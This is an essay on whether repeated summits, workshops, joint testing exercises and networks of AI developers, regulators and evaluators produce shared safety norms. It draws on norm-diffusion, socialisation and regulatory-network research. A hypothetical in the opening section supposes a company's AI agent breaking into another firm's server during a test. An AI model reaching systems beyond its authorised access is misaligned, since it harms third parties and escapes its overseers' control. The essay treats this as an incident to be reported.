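# Whether repeated meetings of AI developers, regulators and evaluators create shared safety norms

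## What a convening is and what would count as changed conduct

A convening is an organised meeting, or series of meetings, at which people from different organisations exchange knowledge or agree on practice. Since November 2023, governments, AI companies and the organisations that test AI models have met at summits, workshops and joint testing exercises. They do so partly in the hope of developing shared safety norms, meaning expectations about how a company should test a model and what it should do when a model causes harm. The meetings produce plenty of documents, but it is harder to establish whether anyone acts differently afterwards, because conduct has many causes and companies make most of the relevant decisions in private.

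It is hard to tell whether a meeting changed what a company later did. On 14 May 2026 NIST, the US government's standards agency, held a one-day workshop on AI incident management in Gaithersburg, Maryland. The programme covered attacks on AI systems, then misuse and malfunction, and ended with breakout groups on how to respond to each. Speakers included staff of Google, Amazon Web Services and Japan's AI safety institute. Suppose that two members of a company's safety team attended, and that in September one of the company's models, working as an agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer on its own), got into another firm's server during a test. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), who proposed a national hub for AI incident reports, asked whether a company that found a dangerous flaw in its model would tell the world, notify the government in confidence or quietly patch it.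 Suppose this company notified the government within two days. It might have done the same if nobody from its safety team had attended the workshop.

The workshop may not be why the company notified the government. The other firm may have noticed the intrusion first, so the company could not have kept it quiet. A statute may have required the notice. Or the company may have had a two-day rule in its handbook since 2025, and sent people to Gaithersburg because it already took the subject seriously. Before crediting the workshop, an investigator would want to see the company's incident procedures from before and after May, a record of who argued for telling the government and why, and how similar companies that stayed away behaved. The best single clue would be something specific, such as a definition or a deadline, that the staff first encountered at the workshop and then applied in September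 despite advice to wait.

### Who takes part, and with what power

Developers, the companies that train frontier AI models (the most capable of their time), have most of the power. They control the model, choose its release date, and decide who may test it unless a law or contract settles the matter. Meetings can give them outside support for their safety claims, early notice of weak safeguards, and a chance to shape the rules. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, used its slides for the NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), to warn against reporting deadlines too short for thorough analysis.

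Regulators can compel action within the limits of their statutes, but they lack knowledge of how AI systems work and fail. The companies they oversee hold much of that knowledge.

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models. Most have the technical staff but work by agreement, because they cannot order a company to pause a deployment or punish it for going ahead, as *Signals in the Noise* (2026) notes of the earliest ones, in Britain, the United States and Japan. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In May 2026 it reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that, with those agreements,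 every major US developer took part in voluntary testing before release, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments.

An institute therefore wants access and testing time from a meeting. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* puts a light round of automated tests, with checking and reporting, at one to two weeks. The most thorough tests, in which experts probe the model at length, can take several weeks. A developer with a launch date may not want to wait that long.

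Private evaluators are companies and non-profits that test models they did not build. They also need access to models, and a reputation for sound methods, because they exert influence mainly by publishing what they find. No evaluator, public or private, can yet certify a model as safe. UK AISI judged the science of evaluation too immature for that.

### Kinds of meeting

Summits bring together heads of government, ministers and company heads, and the main AI series has met roughly every six to twelve months. According to Voice&Data's *UN chief calls for science-based global AI governance* (2026), the keynote speakers at one session of India's AI Impact Summit were the UN secretary-general, the president of Microsoft and Singapore's digital minister. The guest list can be narrow. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) wrote that heads of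 state sat with technology executives at the G7 meeting of June 2026 while the rest of the world looked on. Finlay contrasted this with the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 researchers from many regions and disciplines.

A summit usually produces a declaration or a set of voluntary promises. Before the Bletchley summit, the British government asked developers to publish their safety policies. To help readers compare those policies, it issued *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which lists nine groups of practices, from risk thresholds to audits of training data. The government called the list a "potential menu" and said it was not mandating any combination. The White House accord of late September 2026 was also voluntary. Company heads agreed in it to work with independent auditors, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation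 of Super Intelligence Force*.

A technical workshop brings together engineers, incident responders and officials who write guidance. It lasts a day or two and produces slides and notes, some of which feed into later guidance. At its May workshop, NIST said it planned to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover attacks on AI and to produce separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction.

In a joint testing exercise, several evaluators run agreed tests on the same model and compare scores. In 2024 the British and American institutes planned at least one such exercise on a publicly accessible model, along with staff exchanges, according to a British government text quoted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Where the scores differ, the exercise exposes a disagreement about method that a panel discussion could leave hidden. For example, two teams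 that both claim to measure hacking ability may discover only then that they measure different things.

A standing network has a membership and scheduled meetings, so the same people meet repeatedly. The chief example is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) traces it to the Seoul summit of May 2024. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Network publishes guidance on testing. NIST also runs a standing body, the AI Consortium, with a different kind of membership. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium,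 Invites New Members*, it began in 2023 with more than 280 organisations and now works through six task groups.

Industry forums include only companies. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists the Frontier Model Forum's members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies use the forum to share information about exploitable flaws, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities, and to fund safety research.

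Unofficial dialogues bring together academics, former officials and company scientists who speak for themselves, often across a border with little official contact. They may end with a joint statement or with nothing in writing. Official talks can also leave little in writing. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open an AI dialogue by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Their presidents then met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The US Treasury secretary said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of that agreement in any written statement from the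 talks.

The main meetings up to November 2026 were these:

| Date | Meeting | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | Summit | UK government |
| May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Summit | *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* |
| November 2024 | First meeting of the Network | Standing network | *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* |
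| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | Summit | *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, India | Summit | Voice&Data |
| 14 May 2026 | NIST workshop on AI incident management | Technical workshop | NIST |
| June 2026 | G7 meeting with technology executives | Summit | Finlay |
| July 2026 | First UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva | Intergovernmental dialogue | Finlay |
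| July 2026 | Network meeting with industry and civil society, Seoul | Standing network | UK AISI |
| Late September 2026 | White House meeting with company heads | Summit | Hindustan Times |
| 19 November 2026 | US and Chinese presidents, Shenzhen | Summit | The Straits Times |

### Norms for testing and for reporting

A norm is a shared expectation about how a certain kind of actor ought to behave, so a line in a declaration is not yet a norm. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) complained that policy discussions often use the word for policy instruments that are not norms. The "ought" distinguishes a norm from a common practice. If every developer tests its models before release because customers pay for tested models, testing is a common practice. It becomes a norm once a developer that skips the tests owes the others an explanation.

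Socialisation is the process by which newcomers take on a group's norms, to varying depths. An official who is new to the Network may attach a note on method to every test result because other members do, and may later come to think a result without one is worthless. *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe*, a collection on how European institutions affect those who work in them, examines the conditions under which socialisation leads to internalisation, where an actor follows a norm without weighing reward and penalty each time. Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, an article on how norms spread between states, places internalisation last, after a norm has emerged and then "cascaded" from one actor to many. Outside observers can't tell an internalised norm from a well-enforced rule until somebody removes the reward or the penalty.

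Evaluation is the structured testing of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. A first norm for evaluation is that whoever publishes a test result should disclose the settings that produced it. A model's score depends on how the testers word the task, whether they give the model tools such as a web browser, and whether they have switched off its safeguards or trained it further on similar problems. A model that fails a hacking task when given only a prompt may pass with software that lets it run code and correct its errors. Without the settings, a reader cannot tell whether two scores differ because the models differ or because the tests did. The Network's guidance therefore covers the conditions under which a model generates its answers as well as the criteria for scoring them. However, Canada's institute, in a piece that UK AISI summarises, argued for openness about purpose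 and method while withholding material such as test questions on biological weapons and ways of breaking safeguards.

A norm for incident reporting has to specify what counts as an incident, who must be told, and how soon. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) count events that caused or could have caused harm, including near misses. A company that counts only actual damage would have nothing to report if its agent reached another firm's server but did nothing there.

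The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuous exchange among developers, researchers and governments for learning and prevention. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority within a fixed period after the event. A company can diligently share information with its competitors and still tell governments nothing. The Forum also advised against information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a duty to report. This advice is sensible if such a duty would deter companies from sharing, but it also suits any company that would prefer the authorities not to know.

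Even the form of an AI incident report is unsettled. ISO/IEC 25870, an international standard in preparation, is meant to define the data such a report should contain. NIST has published slides comparing existing reporting schemes for medical devices, consumer products and software flaws with the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. In July 2026 the Atlantic Council still said that AI incidents were reported inconsistently, if at all.

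### Five levels of effect

The effects of a meeting on a participant can be sorted into five levels. The last three examples return to the invented company.

1. **Attended.** The company's people were in the room. Google's crisis-response staff appear on the speaker list for NIST's May workshop.
2. **Agreed a text.** The participants put their names to common wording, as company heads did in the White House accord on independent auditors.
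3. **Changed written procedures.** After the workshop, the company rewrites its incident manual so that near misses count and a named official hears of them within two days.
4. **Decided differently in a real case.** In September the safety team reports an intrusion that the old manual would have let it handle internally.
5. **Kept to it when it was costly.** The next incident comes a week before a major launch, a competitor is about to release a similar model, and the company reports anyway.

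Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. People attend meetings to learn what competitors are doing, or because their absence would be noticed. Negotiators get many signatures on a text by wording it so loosely that signatories need not change anything. An organisation may adopt a new manual while its staff work as before, which researchers call decoupling. A company may risk little by reporting a single minor incident, so the report is weak evidence of what it would do when reporting could block a launch or lead to a lawsuit.

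Reaching a higher level does not show what caused the change either. A company could reach the fifth level because a new law required it to, without having sent anyone to a workshop. Companies that attend may also have had larger safety teams or more cautious managers than the rest beforehand. If they later report more incidents, the difference may be a selection effect, reflecting which companies chose to come. Anyone assessing a meeting's influence therefore needs evidence both of how far conduct changed and of whether the meeting changed it. The manual from before the workshop is relevant to both questions.

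Organisers publish guest lists and declarations, and developers publish some of their procedures, but companies mostly keep their decisions in real cases private. The public may never learn of a near miss that staff handled well. A thin public record at the fourth and fifth levels is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened there. A long list of summits is also weak evidence of activity at those levels.

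## The case that repeated meetings change what participants think is right

Suppose a company reports an incident a week before a launch, although no law requires it to and nobody outside would have found out. Its staff may have reported it because they think hiding it would be wrong. Constructivist scholars of international politics hold that people learn such convictions partly from those they deal with, so meetings can change what participants think is right. These scholars accept that governments and companies pursue their interests, but argue that these actors work out what their interests are partly by asking what kind of actor they are and what others of that kind do.

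An early version of the argument concerned postwar Europe. As Finnemore and Sikkink retell it, officials who often work together on technical tasks become predictable to one another, then trust one another out of habit, and eventually identify with one another enough that their norms change, even if nobody intends it. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that unofficial diplomacy may work in a similar way.

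Joint testing of AI models is technical work of this kind. If two institutes get different scores for the same model, each has to learn which test runs the other throws out, and why, to explain the difference. After several rounds, one team may start throwing out the same runs as the other, at first to make the scores comparable and later because keeping those runs seems careless.

### How a norm spreads

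Finnemore and Sikkink argue that different people, with different motives, drive a norm at each stage of its life. A norm emerges through norm entrepreneurs, who have strong views about how others should behave and try to persuade them. Henry Dunant, for example, was a Genevan banker who helped found what became the Red Cross after witnessing the battle of Solferino in 1859. He and his colleagues wanted a treaty to protect the wounded and the people caring for them. Commanders were used to treating captured medical staff as spoils of war, so the founders had to convince them that sparing the wounded was compatible with winning.

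Such campaigners are hard to explain without empathy, altruism or belief in the idea itself. They also need an organisation to work from, and its make-up affects what they can promote. Economists at the World Bank, for instance, resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify many costs and benefits. An evaluator who wanted every developer to report near misses could work through the Network, whose members are governments, or through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers. The two bodies would probably produce different norms.

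Once enough states have adopted a norm, the rest follow faster. Campaigners for women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to win over twenty states, about a third of the total in 1930. Until then, no state gave women the vote without strong pressure from a movement at home. Some forty-eight more states gave women the vote in the next twenty years, and domestic pressure was no longer necessary. The campaign against landmines reached 60 states, also a third, in May 1997, and by Finnemore and Sikkink's count 124 had accepted the ban by that December.

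The late adopters in this "cascade" care about how they look. Governments want legitimacy at home, where citizens increasingly judge them against other countries, and they want to belong to the group of states they identify with. Their leaders want others to think well of them and want to think well of themselves. Campaigners use these motives by publicising the gap between what leaders have promised and what they do.

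At the last stage, people follow the norm without discussing it. Professional training is a major reason, because it teaches people what to value as well as how to do the job. Doctors, for example, learn to put life first, while soldiers learn to sacrifice it for certain goals. When a government agency is staffed mostly by one profession, its policy tends to reflect that profession's values. If AI evaluation became a profession with its own training, its members might routinely disclose their test settings.

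The one-third figure is of limited use for AI. Finnemore and Sikkink offer it as a tentative pattern, and say that nobody has explained why tipping happens or how to predict it. Some campaigns never tip, such as the temperance movement, which failed even though it shared many of its organisers with the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage. The figure also concerns states, of which there are many. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, so one third is two companies, too few for their agreement to count as a cascade.

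Their idea of a critical state applies better to AI. A state is critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state. France and Britain were critical to the landmine ban because both made landmines, and both came out for the ban in mid-1997. A norm of delaying release until outside testers have finished would likewise need every leading developer, because one that ignored it could take the others' customers.

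Researchers can look for evidence of a norm in the reasons people give for acting against it. The United States stayed out of the landmine treaty, but it explained at length why it needed mines in South Korea. It would have had nothing to explain if no norm against mines had existed. Similarly, a developer that skips outside testing and then publishes a careful justification gives some evidence that a norm of outside testing exists. If nobody asks why the developer skipped the testing, the norm probably exists only in written commitments.

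### Calculating, playing a role and being persuaded

Finnemore and Sikkink describe whole populations of states, while Jeffrey Checkel studied what happens to the individuals who attend meetings. His introduction to *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe* lists three mechanisms: strategic calculation, role playing and normative suasion, which is persuasion about what is right.

A participant acting on strategic calculation follows the group's rule to gain a reward or avoid a penalty. A developer might share test results because the institute offers useful feedback in return, and would stop once the feedback was no longer useful. The developer hasn't yet internalised the rule, although a habit that began this way can continue after the original reason for it is gone.

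Role playing produces the shallower of Checkel's two types of internalisation. A participant learns what the group expects of someone in that position and does it without weighing the consequences each time, whether or not they agree with it. The new official at the Network who attaches a note on method because colleagues do is playing a role. Persuasion produces the deeper type, in which the participant comes to believe that the norm is right. If the official comes to think that a result is worthless without a note, they have been persuaded. Checkel (2004) associated persuasion with "deep cooperation", meaning a shift in preferences or identity.

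Which type a meeting produces matters because people change jobs. An evaluator who was only playing a role could leave a government institute for a developer and soon adopt the developer's practices. One who believed in disclosing test settings would be more likely to argue for it at the new employer.

Checkel expects role playing when contact is long and intense. It comes more easily to people who have already worked in international settings, and less easily to those who attend briefly and keep strong ties at home. Persuasion depends more on the quality of the encounter. It should work best when the problem is new and the listener is unsure and has few settled beliefs that conflict with the message. It should also work better when the speaker has standing in a group that the listener belongs to or wants to join, and argues seriously instead of lecturing. Holding the discussion in private,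 away from political pressure, also helps.

A closed technical workshop and a public summit differ on most of these conditions:

| Condition | Closed technical workshop | Public summit |
|---|---|---|
| Length of contact | A day or two, but the same specialists may return | A day or two, and ministers change between meetings |
| Intensity | Hours of joint work on one problem | Speeches, and short talks between delegations |
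| Novelty | High where specialists have no agreed answer, such as what counts as a near miss | Lower in practice, since delegations arrive with prepared positions |
| Privacy | Participants can admit a failure or change their minds | With the press present, a change of mind looks like a concession |
| Standing of the persuader | Engineers hear from engineers whose work they know | Speakers have political or commercial power but often no shared profession |

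The theory therefore predicts that a closed workshop can persuade people on narrow questions, such as whether to count an intrusion that did no damage, but not that one workshop will give anyone a new role. NIST's incident workshop was too short and, because its slides and speaker list went online, not fully private. Quarterly meetings of the same thirty people should have more effect, and a year-long staff exchange between institutes should have more still. Any change should appear first in engineers' daily work and only later, if at all, in company policy.

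The theory predicts that participants at the summit will calculate their interests and perform for an audience. A company head who promises independent audits beside a president gains prestige and avoids being the one who refused. Nothing in the setting would lead them to rethink what audits are for. But an audience helps spread a norm that specialists have already worked out, because the late adopters in a cascade respond to esteem and conformity. Without that earlier work, a declaration drafted in one afternoon would give them little to adopt.

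Checkel's conditions favour private meetings of specialists, but specialists seldom decide when a model ships. An incident responder may leave a workshop convinced that the company should notify the government within two days. The responder must then repeat the arguments, with less time and more at stake, to persuade a general counsel who wasn't there.

### Chinese diplomats in security forums

The best-known test of these ideas on a reluctant participant is Johnston's *Social States*, which follows Chinese diplomacy in international security institutions from 1980 to 2000. Johnston wanted to explain why a state would cooperate when cooperation did not serve its material power. China was a good choice because it was growing stronger and its leaders had long suspected that arms control was a way for the two superpowers to keep others weak.

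Johnston distinguished three processes. In mimicking, a newcomer copies what the others do to get by in unfamiliar surroundings, without knowing whether it serves any purpose. Social influence works through status and depends on an audience, because the newcomer conforms to win approval or avoid embarrassment. In persuasion, the newcomer's beliefs change.

He matched the processes to different forums. When China joined the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in 1980, its diplomats had to learn to submit working papers and take part in expert groups, and Beijing gradually built a staff of arms-control specialists to handle the work. Much of this was mimicking, but it had lasting effects because China now employed people whose careers depended on arms control.

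The test ban was a harder case. China had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than a thousand, so a ban would tend to preserve the American lead, yet China signed in 1996. Johnston looked for the usual material reasons for a concession like this, such as payments, technology transfers or threats of sanctions, and found none that could account for it. He found that Chinese officials worried about the country's image and about standing alone against a treaty that most developing countries supported. China's acceptance of limits on landmines, under the convention on conventional weapons, followed a similar pattern.

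His main evidence for persuasion came from the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue in Asia that began in 1994. Chinese officials at first distrusted it as a place where smaller states might gang up on China. Within a few years, some of the diplomats who handled the forum were arguing for multilateral security talks inside their own government. Those arguments are stronger evidence of persuasion than speeches at the forum, because the diplomats had no foreign audience to please at home.

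The Chinese cases give uneven support to the claim that meetings change beliefs. In Johnston's reading, China signed the test ban to protect its reputation, which is a reward even if it isn't a financial one. If the audience had lost interest, China would have had less reason to sign. His search for hidden payments also can't rule out a vaguer calculation, for example that signing would improve relations with Washington in general. Only the regional forum offers evidence that minds changed, and only among a small group of diplomats. They attended repeatedly in a fairly informal setting, which fits the conditions under which Checkel expects minds to change.

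Later scholars have added that influence runs both ways. *Pathways to Socialisation*, a study of China and Russia in peace operations and development aid, notes growing doubts about the idea that senior states educate junior ones. AI meetings have no obvious senior side. Regulators have legal authority while developers know the technology, so an official may adopt a developer's view of what testing is feasible.

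### Experts who agree on what counts as proof

Norms can also enter policy through experts who agree among themselves before governments consult them. In 1992, Peter Haas gave the standard definition of such a group, which he called an "epistemic community". It is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and a claim to know what policymakers need to know about it. Its members share values, a policy goal, beliefs about what causes what, and criteria for deciding which findings to accept.

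An epistemic community differs from an ordinary lobby because its members share tests of validity. Members of a lobby want the same outcome and will use any evidence that helps, while members of an epistemic community agree beforehand on what evidence would show they were wrong, so they can discover their mistakes.

In Haas's account, governments turn to such experts when a problem is technical and leaders are unsure even of their own interests. The experts explain the causes and narrow the options, and some of them move into official posts. Finnemore and Sikkink report that, in his study of the Mediterranean clean-up, ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies for the work and staff them with like-minded ecologists. People who held the ecologists' views then ran the agencies, so the influence of those views no longer depended on the next conference.

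AI evaluators meet some of Haas's criteria. Those at the Network's institutes share a policy goal, and governments are highly uncertain about frontier AI, as his theory requires. The evaluators are weakest on shared tests of validity because their science is still immature, as UK AISI acknowledged. Until they agree on when a low score means that a model lacks an ability and when it means only that the testers failed to elicit it, a government can pick the expert whose answer it prefers. Joint testing is a sensible way to work towards that agreement.

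### What a survey of European officials found

The strongest evidence against the constructivist case comes from the European Commission, the European Union's executive, where the case should have held. The Commission proposes EU laws, chooses most of its own staff and tells them not to take orders from any national government. Its senior officials work there for years. If the Commission can't change its own employees' views, a one-day workshop for other organisations' employees is unlikely to change theirs.

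Hooghe (2005), in *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization*, analysed 198 questionnaires from top European Commission officials, 105 from the mid-1990s and 93 from 2002. At first glance, socialisation seemed to have worked. Averaged over thirteen policy areas, 65 per cent of the officials favoured decisions at European level, compared with 56 per cent of national elites and 53 per cent of the public. No official in the 2002 survey claimed a purely national identity, while more than 40 per cent of citizens did.

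To find out where these views came from, Hooghe then scored each official from one to seven on support for supranationalism, the belief that European institutions rather than member states should be the central pillars of EU government. She compared the scores with length of service, controlling for nationality, party ideology, earlier career and other factors. Each additional year in the Commission was associated with a rise of 0.014 points. At that rate, an official who started out neutral would need 71 years to become mildly supranationalist. Given her standard error, the true effect could be zero, and even at the top of the 95 per cent confidence interval the change would take about 24 years.

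The officials' home countries explained far more. Those from federal states such as Germany and Belgium, who had grown up with divided sovereignty, were more willing to accept another level of government than those from Britain or France. With other factors held equal, an official from one of the least federal countries scored about 3.8 and one from the most federal about 5.7. Officials who had spent longer in a national civil service were slightly less supportive. Selection played a part too, but only about a quarter of the officials said they had joined because they believed in European integration, and 39 per cent mentioned building a career.

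Newcomers also did not absorb the institution's norms faster than long-serving officials, although the theory had led Hooghe to expect that they would. They were busy learning how the institution worked. One recently appointed Italian official told her that "in the beginning most of the effort is in understanding." A first-time participant at an AI workshop may well spend the day doing the same.

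Constructivists can find support in Hooghe's own data. Among the 78 officials who joined before thirty, the yearly effect was more than five times as large, and the same one-point change would take about 13 years. Hooghe concluded that Commission socialisation was concentrated in this group, who arrived with little experience to unlearn. This may be relevant to AI evaluation, a young field that employs many people at the start of their careers. But the estimate is based on few people, and its margin of error runs from roughly seven years to seventy. Length of service is also an awkward measure of socialisation, because more than half of the officials Hooghe interviewed for the first survey had left by September 2001. If those who disagreed with the Commission were more likely to leave, the people who remained would look socialised without having changed.

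The better reply is that she asked about national sovereignty, on which people form opinions at school, at home and through political parties, long before they take a job in Brussels. Hardly anybody grows up with an opinion on how many attempts an AI model should get at a hacking task. Participants have fewer settled views on a question that new, so Checkel's conditions for persuasion are easier to meet. This advantage is smaller with experienced participants, such as security engineers and company lawyers, who have their own professional habits about what to disclose.

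The effect of socialisation shrinks further when a norm affects someone's career prospects. Hooghe compared support for supranationalism with support for keeping national governments out of the Commission's affairs. The second norm directly affected promotions, because governments had informal quotas of top posts. In the first survey, background and experience explained about 23 per cent of the variation in supranationalism, and self-interest about 9 per cent. For the norm about national influence, self-interest alone explained 32 per cent and outweighed socialisation. That pattern did not hold in 2002, after a corruption scandal had forced the Commission to rewrite its personnel rules.

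An evaluator gives up little by disclosing test settings, so meetings might teach that norm. A safety engineer who reports an incident just before a launch could lose a bonus or a promotion, and the employer who decides on both was not at the meeting. Statistical studies of states that belong to the same organisations, and the history of Cold War scientists who met across the blocs, offer evidence on whether contact can outweigh such pressures. Hooghe's test for telling belief from calculation is whether people's views change when their material incentives do. For AI, that would mean checking whether an evaluator who had learned at the Network to disclose every setting still thought it right after taking a job at a developer that preferred not to.

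## The case that regulators learn common methods from one another

An evaluator who already wants comparable scores may start disclosing test settings, with no change in conviction, once a colleague at a meeting points out which settings affect the scores. On this view, meetings work by passing information and technique between officials who already share a goal. Meetings have to achieve less here than on the constructivist view, because people can learn a technique in an afternoon, while Hooghe found little change in conviction over years of service.

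### From foreign ministries to direct contact

Keohane and Nye (1974), in *Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations*, drew attention to parts of different governments dealing directly with each other, without close guidance from cabinets or heads of government. Scholars of international politics had until then treated each state as a single actor. Officials are more likely to deal directly with their foreign counterparts if they know them personally, or if their department is quarrelling with another in their own government and has reason to look for allies abroad. For example, a safety institute that wanted longer test periods could cite its foreign counterparts when arguing against a trade ministry that wanted faster launches.

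In the 1990s the lawyer Anne-Marie Slaughter built a theory of world order on such contacts. The state was not disappearing, Slaughter (1997) wrote, but "unbundling" into courts, regulators and ministries that each worked with their counterparts abroad. Her later book, *A New World Order* (2004), sorts these transgovernmental networks by what they do:

- In an information network, regulators exchange ideas, techniques and experience.
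- In an enforcement network, they help one another to apply existing laws, for example by sharing information on suspects.
- In a harmonisation network, they align their rules, usually because a treaty or trade agreement tells them to.

The AI safety institutes' Network is mainly an information network, since most of its members have no enforcement powers and no treaty requires them to align their rules.

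Slaughter argued that government networks make national rules more alike, help states comply with international agreements, and improve cooperation. Her chapter on these effects opens with Joel Klein, a former head of antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, praising a workshop where "frontline enforcers can meet one another and try to solve common practical problems". Such a workshop could succeed without changing officials' values, though Slaughter did not rule out such changes, since she also hoped that networks would "socialize" officials.

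Kal Raustiala (2002) argued that networks of regulators mostly export the rules of the strongest regulator. The agency with the largest market and the most experienced staff has the most to offer, so weaker agencies take its training and often its rules. If every AI institute came to use the same hacking test, the reason might be that the test was the best available, or that it came from the institute with the most staff to explain it. A small institute that adopts the test also adopts its designers' judgement about which dangers matter.

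### Four ways a method can spread

Agencies can adopt the same method without learning from one another. In *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) asked why so many countries adopted free-market policies and democracy in the late twentieth century. They define diffusion as one government's choice systematically depending on earlier choices elsewhere. By that definition, it would not be diffusion if two AI institutes independently abandoned a test in the same month because a new model had scored full marks on it.

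Simmons and her co-authors distinguish four routes of diffusion. In coercion, a powerful state or organisation changes the incentives of a weaker one, for instance by attaching conditions to a loan. In competition, countries respond to their equals, as when one cuts taxes because its rivals for investment have cut theirs. In learning, officials change their beliefs about a policy's effects because of evidence from elsewhere. In emulation, states copy a leader or a peer group without good evidence that the policy works. They sometimes emulate policies they cannot carry out, as when developing countries signed treaties on welfare rights that they lacked the money to honour.

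Take a small AI safety institute that has always given a model one attempt at each hacking task. It now adopts a larger institute's method, which allows ten attempts and supplies tools for running code. The reasons for the switch would leave different traces:

| Route | Why the small institute switches | What its records would show | When it would drop the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | The larger institute shares results only with users of its method | A demand before the switch, and perhaps objections from staff | When it no longer needs the results |
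| Competition | Developers prefer institutes whose results they can reuse elsewhere | Rival institutes switching first, and worry about losing access to models | When developers stop caring which method it uses |
| Learning | A trial finds dangerous abilities that the old test missed | A comparison of both methods, and adjustments to the new one | When another method does better in a trial |
| Emulation | The institutes it most admires use the method | No trial, and perhaps too few staff to run the method properly | When the admired institutes move on |

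Economists model learning as Bayesian updating, in which people revise the probability they give to a claim as new evidence arrives. Suppose the small institute initially gives a 30 per cent probability to the claim that the ten-attempt method is better at finding dangerous abilities. It expects a comparison on one model to favour that method 80 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 20 per cent of the time if it is false. After one favourable comparison, the probability rises to (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 63 per cent. A second favourable result, on an unrelated model, raises it to about 87 per cent. A meeting helps by giving the institute results from comparisons it lacks the resources to run itself.

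This process does not guarantee a correct answer, as Simmons and colleagues point out. If both comparisons used tasks that suited the larger institute's tools, the small institute would become more confident for a bad reason. Officials also tend to notice famous successes but miss obscure failures. A study by Lee and Strang, in the symposium that Simmons and colleagues introduced, found that rich countries cutting their public workforces acted on evidence that cuts helped the economy and discounted evidence that larger public sectors helped it.

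The routes also overlap. The International Monetary Fund can make a loan conditional on a policy while its economists sincerely persuade the borrower that the policy works. Another study in the symposium found that developing countries signed investment treaties mainly because their competitors had, but they also signed more often in years when such treaties were associated with more foreign investment. Contact between officials seems to matter too. Simmons and her co-authors cite Gray's early research on American states, which found that policies spread more where officials had more intense contact. Either learning or emulation could explain that finding, so a researcher would still need to know whether the officials had looked at the policies' results.

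### The competition agencies' rules on mergers

Competition agencies, which examine whether a merger would leave customers with too little choice, are a well-documented case of regulators who tried to spread common methods through a network. The number of countries with competition laws grew from around twenty in 1980 to over a hundred in 2006, according to *The International Diffusion of Competition Laws*. A company buying a rival might have to notify a dozen agencies, each with its own forms and deadlines, including some in countries where the rival sold nothing. Every attempt since 1947 to create a global competition regime by treaty had failed, as Verdier recounts in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*. In 2001 the agencies formed the International Competition Network (ICN) instead.

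*Surveying the Surveys* (Anderson and Culliford, 2021), by two lawyers who took part, describes how the ICN's group on merger procedure worked. The group first surveyed agencies and outside advisers about what they did and why. Where it found consensus, it drafted recommended practices, each a short statement with comments, and then tried to get members to adopt them. The outside advisers came mostly from law firms and business associations, whose clients wanted fewer and faster reviews. By April 2005 the ICN had adopted eleven non-binding practices. One recommends that agencies review only mergers with a real link to their own country. Another recommends letting companies notify agencies once they seriously intend to merge, without waiting for a signed contract.

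The ICN compiled a rough baseline of adoption of the practices in 2003. By January 2005 it had a fuller study of 53 jurisdictions, drawn from published sources and mostly checked with local lawyers or officials, and had interviewed people in 27 jurisdictions. ICN (2005) found that 46 per cent of members with merger laws had made or proposed changes that brought them closer to the practices. In nearly two-thirds of the interviewed jurisdictions that had changed their systems, interviewees said the practices had helped to start or shape the reform. The project had looked for interviewees in jurisdictions already moving towards the practices, so this proportion probably overstates the practices' influence on members in general.

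The practices shaped reforms more often than they prompted them. An annex to the report lists the influences on 19 jurisdictions. In four (Australia, Brazil, Israel and Mexico), the practices helped to reveal the need for change and shaped what followed. Nine consulted them only after seeing the need for change, and the annex records no role for them in the other six. Agencies that already wanted reform used the practices to design it, as the learning account predicts. Many of those interviewed wanted more help of this kind, and model wording was one of their most common requests (ICN, 2006).

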